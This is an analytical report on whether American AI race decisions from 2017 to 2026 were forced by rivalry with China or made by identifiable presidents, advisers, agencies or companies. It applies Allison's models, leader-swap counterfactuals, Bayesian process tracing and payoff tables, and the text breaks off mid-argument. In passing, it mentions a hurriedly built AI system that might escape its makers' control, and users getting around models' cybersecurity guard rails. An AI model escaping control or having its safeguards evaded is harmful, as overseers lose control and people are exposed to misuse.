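# Are National AI Race Decisions Forced by Competition or Made by Identifiable Actors?

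## National AI policy and the four explanations

National AI policy covers how much public money a government spends on artificial intelligence, what rules it sets for the companies that build AI, and which chips and models may leave the country. For some years, American and Chinese officials have made many of these choices with the other country in mind. People in Washington usually call this a race, which implies that the country's leaders had to act as they did. Other explanations of the same choices point to the habits of agencies, quarrels among officials, or the companies that build and sell AI.

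### One race, opposite policies

US presidents of both parties have said that the country must beat China in AI. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, published as *I Want to Warn the Country* (2025), Joe Biden, a Democrat, said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing the technology. He also said that without safeguards AI could threaten Americans' rights and privacy. Eight days later his Republican successor, Donald Trump, signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In July, in remarks the White House published as *President Trump at AI Summit*, Trump said that America had started the AI race and would win it.

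The Biden and Trump administrations had nearly the same goals for AI but adopted different policies. Biden signed Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the statute notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* record. In Order 14179, Trump then told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich democracies that keeps a database of national AI policies, calls the change a fundamental reorientation. (Its entry attributes the revocation to Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after the revocation.) Chip policy also changed. Biden's administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October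 2022, and Trump allowed some of those sales in December 2025.

Biden and Trump differed most over rules and exports, and much less over whether to build AI infrastructure. On 14 January 2025, the day before his farewell address, Biden signed an order to promote building it. Trump revoked that order too, but he did so in July 2025, on the same day he signed a new order to speed up permits for data centres.

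The change in policy from Biden to Trump is better explained by different ideas of what winning the AI race means than by a change in the race itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 proved the revocation right. That works as a justification after the event, but R1 can hardly have caused the revocation, since Trump would have had to respond to it within hours. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, reports that leading Biden officials feared that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would gain lasting dominance, which is a reason to put slowing China first. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that such AI is near, and Sacks has described victory as a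 world that runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell it abroad. Both are intelligible ways to compete, so something other than the race must explain why each administration chose the one it did.

Choices of this sort are race decisions: government choices on AI spending, rules or exports that officials defend by the need to stay ahead of, or catch up with, another country. They come in four main kinds, with an example of each:

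- Public money: the Pentagon's request to Congress for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, by Transformer's figures.
- Deregulation: in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at the preemption of state AI laws, that is, at overriding them with a national rule, as the law firm Lathrop GPM recounts in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*.
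- Chip exports: on 13 January 2026 the Commerce Department's licensing office announced, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case.
- Review of new models: on 2 June 2026 Trump signed Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners.

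The last of these fits the definition less well than the others, because a review can slow a release. Trump nonetheless presented the order as serving dominance as well as security, and ruled out any mandatory licence. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, calls it the first order to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced models can do before problems occur.

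### Allison and the missiles in Cuba

Long before anyone spoke of an AI race, Graham Allison gave political scientists a way to sort such explanations in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), which he expanded into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971. Both works concern the events of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, and the Soviets removed the missiles. Allison observed that most analysts explain such events by treating each country as a single person with reasons. They ask what goal the Soviet Union had and show that the missiles were a sensible way to achieve it. But a government is a "conglomerate of large organizations and political actors", and Allison thought that treating it as one mind hid a good deal.

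Allison made the point with a game of chess. An observer who sees only the moves on a screen, and not who makes them, would naturally guess that there is one player with a plan to win. After several games, though, the observer might notice the king's rook, bishop and their pawns repeatedly attacking in the same way, and begin to suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or the black rook might make a move that leads to the loss of a black knight and gains the team nothing, but makes the rook the chief guardian of the "palace" on its side of the board. The observer might then suspect that several players share control of the pieces and bargain over them.

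Allison's three models explain events in different ways. In the rational actor model (called "rational policy" in Allison's paper), an event is a choice by the nation, and the analyst looks for the goal behind it. In the organizational process model, it is an output of organizations, and the analyst looks for the procedure that was already in place. In the governmental politics model, it is the result of bargaining, and the analyst asks who the players were and what power each had.

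The Soviets did not camouflage the missile sites until American U-2 spy planes had found them.

The rational actor model has trouble explaining why a government that wanted secrecy would leave its sites in plain view from the air. Perhaps it wanted the Americans to see them, but then the later camouflage makes no sense. Allison objected that an imaginative analyst can always find a goal that fits any act, so finding one does not explain this act.

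The organizational process model does much better, since it can explain why the sites were visible without assuming that anyone decided they should be. The Soviet Union had never built nuclear missile bases abroad. Its leaders handed the work to existing departments, which followed procedures that nobody had adapted to Cuba. Soviet troops who were supposed to be undercover even decorated their barracks with Red Army stars that pilots could see from above.

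An analyst using the governmental politics model would look for a dispute, say between officials who wanted speed and officials who wanted concealment, and ask who lost. Allison knew too little about Soviet politics to do that, and Soviet records later showed that the circle of advisers he had imagined around the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not exist. The model is useful on the American side, where the evidence is good. Most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted air strikes, but some of those closest to him, including Robert Kennedy, wanted a blockade, and the United States imposed one. The model therefore depends heavily on inside information, which is much scarcer for Beijing than for Washington.

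In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) acknowledged that Allison's scheme had enormous influence on teaching and research, but found that few people had examined its internal logic. After examining it, they concluded that all three models need substantial reformulation. That is a reason to borrow Allison's questions without treating the models as finished theories, and to define each explanation narrowly enough that evidence could count against it.

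### The four explanations

More than one of the following explanations can be true of the same decision. A company might persuade an official, who then wins an argument by proposing a tool that an agency already has. The importance of each factor depends on how different the outcome would have been without it.

Structural competition is the explanation that rivalry between states with no authority above them compels each to race. It is a stricter version of the rational actor model. The looser version lets a state have any goal, so an analyst can always find one that fits. Structural competition fixes the goal. Because no one will protect a state that falls behind, each must keep up in any technology that could give a rival military or economic power. This explanation can be tested, because if rivalry compels states to race, successive leaders should act much alike whatever their characters.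 Allison quotes the international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau, who claimed an "astounding continuity" in American, British and Russian foreign policy regardless of who the statesmen were. Changes of government are therefore a natural test, and the one in January 2025 seems to count against structural competition, at least as an account of rules and exports. A defender can answer that rivalry fixes the aim but leaves the means open. That may be right, but structural competition would then explain only why Washington cares so much about AI, not why it repealed a particular rule or licensed a particular chip.

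Agencies tend to handle new problems with the tools they already have, and a standing procedure for doing so is called an organizational routine. In June 2026, the White House banned two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guard rails. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to rely on export controls, the laws that require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, because no safety law specific to AI existed. The case only partly supports the explanation, because the White House used an existing tool but chose to act. Stronger evidence would be an agency doing to AI what it had earlier done to some other technology, with no one at the top asking for it.

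In the bureaucratic bargaining explanation, a decision results from a contest among officials with different posts, interests and access to the leader, and the outcome may be one that none of them wanted. Signs of it include delays, drafts that change from week to week, and a result that matches the wishes of whoever saw the president last. Trump approved the H200 sales after weeks of deliberation with advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In May 2026 he backed away from an expected order on AI, then signed one in June, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Neither is strong evidence of bargaining on its own, because every president consults advisers, and a president can change course without anyone having won or lost an argument. To show that bargaining shaped these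 decisions, one would need evidence that the advisers wanted different things and of whose view prevailed.

Allison's bargainers all hold government posts, which leaves out the companies. Industry capture occurs when an industry's own actions turn policy away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Each part of that definition needs its own evidence, and a company's profit from a policy is not enough, since a policy can benefit both the public and Nvidia. The industry has acted. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan. Both details come from an article in Transformer, which has its own stake in the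 matter, as it discloses that its main funder is a foundation the article lists among those who appear to have shaped Biden's policy. The industry is also divided. Nvidia has argued against chip controls and Anthropic for tighter ones, so "the industry's interest" has to mean a particular company's interest in a particular decision. Companies that call for restraint are accused of capture too. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown, Sacks replied that this smacked of "regulatory capture".

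Structural competition implies the decision was forced, meaning almost any government in the same international position would have made it. The other three explanations attribute the decision to an identifiable actor, a named person, office or company whose absence or different choice would probably have changed it. Organizational routine is unusual among these three because an agency can be an identifiable actor even when nobody inside it felt they were making a choice.

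### Who decides in Washington

- The president signs executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which the next president can revoke.
- White House staff draft the plans and settle disputes between departments. In Order 14179 Trump gave the job of writing an AI plan to the advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency.
- The Commerce Department licenses chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security.
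- The Treasury helps to design the voluntary review of new models and leads the work on a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys military AI; the director of its National Security Agency decides which models count as powerful enough for review.
- Congress votes the money and can pass statutes that outlast a president.
- The states pass AI laws of their own, unless a national rule overrides them.

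### Turning points, 2017 to 2026

By Transformer's account, the American fear of losing an AI race to China dates from 2017.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2021: The US National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, calls for a five-fold rise in Pentagon AI spending.
- October 2022: Biden's administration restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
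- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Order 14110; DeepSeek releases R1.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Order 14179 on AI dominance.
- July 2025: The administration publishes its plan for "global dominance" in AI, the White House's *AI Action Plan*.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a 25% surcharge.
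- December 2025: Trump signs the order on preemption of state AI laws.
- 13 January 2026: The Commerce Department issues the rule that puts the H200 decision into effect.
- March 2026: China releases its 15th Five-Year Plan, which mentions exploring paths to general AI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Order 14409 on voluntary review of new models.
- June 2026: The White House bans Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks.
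- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown, and Trump rejects the idea within days.
- December 2026: Congress has still passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI.

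## What it means for a decision to be forced

Officials who say that competition with China left them no choice could mean several different things, and some of these are much easier to defend than others. Suppose a president cuts safety rules for AI companies and explains that the country had to. The president might be claiming that:

- no alternative existed;
- alternatives existed, but every one of them was much worse;
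- any other leader would have chosen the same;
- states that choose otherwise do not survive.

Taken literally, a forced decision is one with no alternative. Race decisions are almost never forced in this sense, because a government can usually leave things as they are. Trump could have kept Biden's order on safe AI in January 2025 and the export limits on Nvidia's H200 chips that December. Hard limits do exist, but they tend to remove one option and leave several. The export controls of October 2022 stopped Chinese companies from lawfully importing the best American chips, but those companies could still design their own, rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips, or get more out of weaker ones.

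When officials call a decision forced, most probably mean that every alternative was much worse. That may well be true, but the claim is incomplete until someone says for whom the alternatives were worse, and by how much. If a president makes a decision to please donors, rivalry between states did not force it, however good the president's reasons were. Suppose a government could score its options from 0 to 100. If racing scores 90 and restraint scores 10, almost anyone who accepts those scores will race. If restraint scores 85, a leader who worries a little more about accidents will choose restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but not necessarily by much.

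The claim that any other leader would have chosen the same concerns how leaders would act, not the payoffs of their options. It comes closest to the definition of a forced decision, so from here on "forced" means that almost any government in the same position would have made the same choice. The definition says "almost any" because one eccentric leader should not be enough to refute it. This claim and the claim that the alternatives were much worse do not imply each other. If every plausible president relies on the same mistaken intelligence about a rival, they will all race, even where restraint would have served the country better. A leader can also pass up a much better option out of stubbornness or bad advice.

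Whether states that choose otherwise survive depends on what happens after the decision. They could fail to survive even if every leader chose freely.

### How the description changes the answer

Whether almost any government would have made a decision depends on how specifically the decision is described. Every recent US administration has spent public money on AI, and their defeated opponents very probably would have too. It is less clear that another administration would have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers with a 25% surcharge. Hardly any other president would have announced that policy on 8 December 2025, as Trump did, if only because the date is so specific.

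Adding detail to the description of a decision can only lower the share of leaders who would have made it, because each detail could have gone another way. Suppose that nine in ten plausible presidents would have kept some limit on chip sales to China, that four in ten of those would have let the H200 through, and that one in ten of those would have asked for 25%. Then fewer than four in a hundred (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036) would have made the actual decision. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any decision. A writer can therefore make a decision look inevitable by describing it vaguely, or like a personal whim by describing it in detail.

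Two people can therefore seem to disagree without contradicting each other. One says that American investment in AI was bound to happen. The other answers that Trump dropped an AI order in May 2026 and signed one in June, and that neither was inevitable. Both may be right. To argue about the same thing, they have to name the alternative they are comparing the decision with. The useful alternatives are those that somebody with power was considering at the time, or that another government in a similar position adopted. For Washington in 2025, keeping Biden's order is a useful alternative, but having no AI policy at all is not.

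The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a similar point about technology in a 2015 article on technological determinism. Determinists, in his sense, stress how far technology follows its own course and shapes society, while constructivists stress how far people and groups shape technology. Dafoe argued that each side can be right depending on conditions, most prominently the scale of the analysis. A historian who follows one ministry for three years will find choices that could have gone otherwise, while one who follows thirty countries for two centuries will find that most of them ended up with railways, electricity and modern armies.

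This report covers only a few governments over about four years. At that scale we should expect a good deal of choice, and finding it does not refute the claim that competition determines the outcome in the long run.

### The burning house

Arnold Wolfers gives a well-known illustration of compulsion in international relations in *Discord and Collaboration* (1962). He imagines people of very different temperaments inside a house on fire. Nearly all of them run for the exits, and their wish to live and the danger of the fire are enough to explain why. We would need to examine individual psychology only if someone stayed put or didn't notice the fire.

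Wolfers then supposed that the house was merely too hot. Some people would throw open the windows and complain loudly, while others would not mind. To predict who will do what, one has to know the people, and the less overheated the house is, the more one has to know about them.

With AI, then, the first question is how serious the danger is, and the second is what the leaders are like. Three changes to Wolfers's example of a house on fire help answer the first.

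In a small fire, such as a burning wastepaper basket, some people leave and others fetch water. Running is itself risky, since people get hurt on the stairs. Falling a few months behind a rival in AI would be a danger of roughly this size if models can soon be copied. Leaders who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about whether to accept weaker safety rules to avoid it. Permanent military inferiority would be a much greater danger.

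If a burning house has several exits, the fire explains why everyone leaves but not which exit each person takes. Similarly, the Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to beat China, but that shared goal doesn't explain why they chose different policies.

Finally, suppose that only some of the people believe there is a fire. Their actions now depend on their beliefs, so we need to know where those beliefs came from, who raised the alarm, and whether that person profits from it, though the alarm may still be correct. People leave a house about as quickly for a false alarm as for a real one, so when every leader races, we can infer that they share a belief about the danger, but not that the danger is real. When leaders do not share that belief, it matters a great deal who is in office, as the split between Biden's and Trump's advisers over human-level AI suggests.

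Leaders may also matter little in routine business, the opposite extreme from an emergency. According to an article on the political science site Good Authority, different leaders act much alike both in routine business and when the room is on fire, a phrase credited there to Robert Jervis. In the wide range of situations between these extremes, leaders have several reasonable options, and different leaders will often choose differently. Leaders can be interchangeable because of their staff as well as because of their rivals. If two presidents would both have approved a routine licensing rule, for example, the reason may be that neither would have looked at it and the Commerce Department would have written it anyway.

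### Competition as selection

In the burning house, people run because they see the danger. Dafoe proposed a mechanism for technological determinism that does not need anyone to see it. He called it military–economic adaptationism, and it works roughly as natural selection does:

1. States adopt different technologies, and different ways of organizing themselves around them, for all sorts of reasons, including religion, fashion and accident.
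2. Some of these choices make a state richer or stronger in war.
3. States that made the stronger choices conquer, outgrow or intimidate the others, and the others copy them or lose their independence.
4. After long enough, the states that remain look as though each had calculated what would make it powerful, even if few of them did.

Selection can determine the final pattern without determining any single decision. A ruler in such a world is free to ban firearms, but the ban will not last, because either a successor will lift it or a neighbour with firearms will invade.

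Dafoe treated this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows for mild forms of constructivism. In this theory, fierce military and economic competition leaves few paths open, but when competition is weak, consumer tastes or the interests of powerful groups can determine the path instead.

Western powers threatened both Japan and China in the nineteenth century. Japan began to remake its economy after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, but China did not begin comparable changes until some three decades later, after Japan had beaten it in a war. China suffered heavily for the delay but survived. Economists and historians still argue about why the two responded so differently to similar threats. Competition forced very little on the scale of a decade, since one state adapted and the other did not, but it seems to have forced a great deal over a century,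 since both countries industrialized.

Dafoe's mechanism is therefore a poor explanation of any race decision between 2022 and 2026. Selection works by eliminating states that fail to compete, which takes time. No country has yet collapsed because it lacked a good AI model, and conquest has wiped out very few states since 1945. A defender could argue that leaders know the history and copy the likely winner in advance. This is plausible, but it depends on what leaders believe and how they weigh the drawbacks, so it raises the same doubts as the example of the house where only some people see a fire. A defender could also argue that advanced AI will bring such large advantages so quickly that selection will take years instead of generations. That is a forecast, and the officials who make these decisions disagree about it.

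### Leaders who died in office

To test the claim that any leader would have made the same decision, we could change only the leader and see whether the decision changed. Elections are a poor test because whatever brings in a new leader, such as a recession or a lost war, may also change the policy.

Sometimes chance replaces a leader while a country's position stays the same, which helps show whether that position forced its policy. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001), an article defending the study of individuals in international relations, begins with the death of Czarina Elizabeth of Russia in January 1762. Russia, Austria and France had nearly defeated Prussia and planned to carve it up. Elizabeth hated the Prussians, but her successor, Peter, idolized their king, Frederick the Great. He made peace and ordered the Russian armies home. Russia's position among the powers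 had not changed in those weeks, but its policy had reversed. Peter's wife, Catherine, soon overthrew him, but Austria and France never regained the advantage, and Prussia survived. The article quotes a historian's remark that if Elizabeth had lived a little longer, scholars would by now have shown in convincing detail that Prussia's collapse was inevitable.

One striking death proves little about leaders in general, since deaths that changed nothing do not get into articles. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying every death they could use. From a list of 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they picked out those who died in office and excluded assassinations, which may be responses to events in the country. They had enough data on economic growth for 57 of the remaining deaths, from causes such as heart attacks, cancer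 and air crashes. The timing of these deaths was essentially random, so any unusual change in growth afterwards was probably the result of the change of leader.

Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. They could not simply ask whether growth rose, because a successor may be better or worse than the dead leader, and across the 57 deaths the average change was in fact almost zero. Instead they measured whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. Their statistic was

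J = average over all deaths of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² / T)

Here σ² is how much growth in that country normally varies from year to year, and T is the number of years on each side, five. The denominator is the squared change expected from ordinary fluctuations. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. Jones and Olken found 1.312, so the changes had about 31% more variance than ordinary fluctuations would produce.

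If each new leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by the square root of (J − 1) × σ² / T. With a typical σ of 6 percentage points, that is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is very large for growth. If leaders had no effect, a result this strong would turn up about 6 times in 100 on this test, and about 2 times in 100 on a second test that compared each change with other years in the same country. Jones and Olken also repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as it should.

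Leaders' effect on growth came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies about 2.1 percentage points of growth for each standard deviation in leader quality. For the 22 leaders of democracies, it was 1.00, the value expected if leaders did not matter. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and undetectable where parties existed.

These findings carry over to AI policy less than a quick reading suggests, in both directions. The result for democracies does not show that American presidents are interchangeable, because J stays near 1 both when leaders have no power and when each leader resembles the one before. When a president dies in office, the vice president takes over, normally from the same party, as Harry Truman did when Franklin Roosevelt died in 1945. In January 2025, by contrast, the new president came from the other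 party and had campaigned against the last one. We can learn little about such a change from the deaths in the sample.

Growth is also a poor measure of a leader's influence on AI policy, because a leader could completely rewrite a country's AI rules without changing growth detectably. Jones and Olken did examine policies directly, and found that leaders had a clear effect on monetary policy, mostly among autocrats. They found no persuasive evidence of an effect on fiscal, trade or security policy, which cover most race decisions. But their data on these were thin. They had tariff figures for only 16 of the 57 deaths, and wars are rare, so this result neither supports nor undermines the view that individuals decide AI policy.

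China is also hard to place. It is an autocracy, and Mao's death in 1976 is one of the most dramatic cases in the study, with growth rising from an average of 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards. But it also has a ruling party, and there was no detectable effect in autocracies with parties.

*Do Leaders Matter?* shows that some leaders have made a great difference, but as the World Bank paper *Leader Value Added* points out, this reveals little about the contribution of any particular leader. The finding rules out the extreme view that leaders never matter and, for autocracies, shifts the burden of proof slightly toward those who deny a leader's influence. Finding out who or what produced a given race decision requires studying that decision.

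### Swapping the leader

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) describes two ways to test a causal claim without an experiment. One can compare actual cases, or argue about what would have happened without the supposed cause. Comparing Biden's AI policy with Trump's is an example of the first method, but the race itself changed between 2023 and 2025, which weakens the comparison. That leaves the counterfactual argument, which for a claim about leaders usually means asking what would have happened with someone else in office.

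In The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls how he studied the rise of American power in the early twentieth century. At each important turning point, he imagined the president's most plausible rival in office and asked whether the United States would still have become a global leader. The most plausible rival is a better choice than a random citizen because the system might really have put that person in office.

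The obvious person to swap in for Trump in January 2025 is Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, who lost the 2024 election to him. It is very unlikely that Harris would have revoked Biden's AI order on her first day in office, but she would probably have kept promoting data centres, as Biden did in his last week. By this test, the revocation was not forced and the push to build probably was, though the test compares only these two candidates.

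Testing whether a decision was forced by swapping candidates can confuse domestic pressure with rivalry between states. If no candidate can win an American election without promising to beat China, every candidate will make that promise, and the policy will look forced. But the pressure would then come from American voters, or from the donors who pay for campaigns. The claim about competition concerns any government in the same international position, so one may have to swap more than the president. One could consider the same president with a different AI adviser, or without Nvidia, and the identifiable actor may be someone who has never held office.

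A swap of this kind has to be imagined, and people tend to imagine what they already believe. As a partial guide, Byman and Pollack argue that individuals matter more when a leader holds concentrated power, when institutions are in conflict, and in times of great change. American AI policy fits this description fairly well. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, so presidents act by order, and the technology changes within months. That is a reason to start with decent odds that individuals made a given decision, but it is not evidence about the decision itself.

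### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Evidence about a single decision comes mostly from the order of events and from records of who said what to whom. Political scientists use a method called process tracing, in which they work out what traces each explanation would have left in the sequence of events, then look for them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the two most useful tests.

In a hoop test, one looks for evidence that should exist if an explanation is true. Failing the test seriously weakens the explanation, but passing it adds little support, because other explanations may pass too. The simplest hoop test is whether the supposed cause came before its effect, and the claim that DeepSeek's R1 led Trump to revoke Biden's AI order more or less fails it.

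A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as a private note in which a president thanks an adviser for changing the president's mind. Finding such a note nearly proves the explanation, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it, since most people who change their minds leave no note.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the tests work this way. Take an invented case. A government has drafted a safety rule for AI companies and then drops it. One explanation is that a single adviser turned the president against the rule, which would otherwise have gone through. The other is that fear of a foreign rival would have sunk it whoever was in the room. Start with even odds, 50% each. Then a record comes to light: the rule was ready to sign on Monday, the adviser saw the president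 alone on Tuesday, and the president dropped it on Wednesday. Suppose such a record would turn up 50% of the time if the adviser was decisive, and 10% of the time if not. The probability that the adviser decided is then

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.25 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 83%

Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. The evidence is five times as likely if the adviser was decisive as if the adviser was not, so even odds become five to one.

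Other kinds of evidence in the same case would have moved the probability by different amounts, again starting from 50% and using invented figures:

| Evidence | Chance of it if the adviser decided | Chance of it if not | Probability that the adviser decided, if it turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president says in public that the race left no choice | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
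| The adviser spoke to the president before the decision (hoop) | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| The Monday-to-Wednesday record | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| A private note thanking the adviser for changing the president's mind (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Public statements are the most plentiful evidence about race decisions, but a president's claim to have had no choice should not change anyone's view of whether the decision was forced, however often the president repeats it. A president who had a choice and wanted to avoid blame would be just as likely to make that claim as one who had none.

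The 83% depends on the numbers that went into it. Someone who started by giving the adviser a 10% chance would end at 36%. Someone who thinks presidents often see an adviser alone the day before a decision might say the record would turn up 30% of the time anyway, and would end at about 63%. A second, equally strong and independent record would raise the original 83% to 96%, but a second newspaper quoting the same official would add almost nothing. The formula is mainly useful for making people say which of these numbers they disagree about.

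### Signatures and duplicate causes

Even someone who applies these tests carefully can make two mistakes. The first is to assume that whoever signed a decision was free to decide otherwise. Only a president can sign an executive order, so the president's signature appears on it whether rivalry compelled the order, an agency drafted it out of habit, or the president came up with it. In the terms of the table, the signature, like the speech, is not evidence for any of these explanations. A signatory whose replacement would have signed the same order is not an identifiable actor, and the person who did make the difference may be a deputy whose name appears nowhere.

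The other mistake arises when several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. Suppose a government is about to loosen a rule on AI. Its generals want this because of a rival, and its largest AI company has persuaded the minister. The government would still loosen the rule if either influence were removed, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither mattered, although between them they settled the question. Each side can also point to the other. The company can say, perhaps correctly, that national security would have required the change anyway.

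One remedy is to imagine both causes absent and ask whether the decision would still have been made. Another is to examine details on which the generals and the company probably wanted different things, such as the date, the exemptions, or who got the first contract. A third is to look for decisions where the pressures conflicted. If rivalry with China favored keeping advanced chips out of the country while Nvidia wanted to sell them there, a decision to allow sales would be some evidence that rivalry had not forced it. This test requires knowing in advance which decision rivalry favors, and Biden's and Trump's advisers disagreed about that.

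## Structural competition between states

People who say that rivalry left a government no choice rarely spell out their reasoning. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own safety.
2. Advanced AI will give large and lasting power to whichever state leads in it.
3. No state can trust a rival to hold back, or check that it is doing so.
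4. A state that slows down falls behind.
5. Therefore each state must race, whoever governs it.

The conclusion that competition forces governments' decisions follows only if the premises hold in a strong form. If a lead lasted only a month, or a safety rule delayed a company by only a week, a government would still have plenty of choice.

### Anarchy and distrust

Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean the absence of a world government, not disorder. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that new technology does not remove it. Nuclear weapons greatly changed how states protect themselves, but each state still had to rely on itself and its allies. Waltz thought the spread of democracy would not remove anarchy either, because a friendly democracy can still turn hostile and no higher authority would stop it.

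The absence of a world government cannot explain why the United States dropped Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, because there was no world government before or after that date. Waltz did not believe that governments always do what their international position requires. He cites Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who said that calling for rearmament against Germany in 1935 would have lost his party the next election. Domestic politics delayed Britain's response even though its position was about as dangerous as a state's can be.

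Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains why states distrust each other even when none of them wants to attack. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts. The same dilemma applies easily to AI, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so other governments cannot rely on a policy of restraint to last. Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The section on international agreement discusses how much inspectors could verify.

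Jervis thought that whether a distrustful state races depends mostly on how badly it would suffer if it cooperated and its rival did not. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could respond late to trouble on the European continent because it was an island, but Austria could not because it was surrounded by strong powers. Americans facing the same Soviet Union disagreed in a similar way about whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Competition in AI would force states to race only if falling behind were more like being invaded than like losing a market.

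### Two payoff tables

The claim that each state must race is easiest to examine as a game between two countries. Each country scores 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 for holding back alone.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a country scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A country therefore always scores higher by racing, although both would prefer the 3 points each gets when both hold back to the 2 each gets when both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses almost the same table to set out the view it opposes.

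Now lower the score for racing alone to 2.5, because a system built in a hurry may fail or escape its makers' control.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Country races | 2.5 | 2 |

The best choice now depends on the rival. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then

- holding back scores 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average;
- racing scores 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p on average.

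If p is the probability that the rival state also holds back, holding back has the higher expected payoff when 1 + 2p is greater than 2 + 0.5p, or when p is above two thirds. At 80%, the expected payoff is 2.6 for holding back and 2.4 for racing. At 50%, it is 2 for holding back and 2.25 for racing.

This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, one where both countries race and one where both hold back. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other, not on the countries' position. A government that puts p at 30% will still race, as would almost any other government with the same belief. But somebody formed that belief, and a leader who can change or test the rival's expectations could change the outcome.

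### Where the 2.5 might come from

People who think the winner of an AI race could regret it usually point to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. If racing alone scores 4 without a catastrophe and −6 with one, its expected score is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × (−6) = 2.5.

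A catastrophe on that scale would not spare the country that held back, however, and the scores should reflect this. The results then depend on where the danger comes from:

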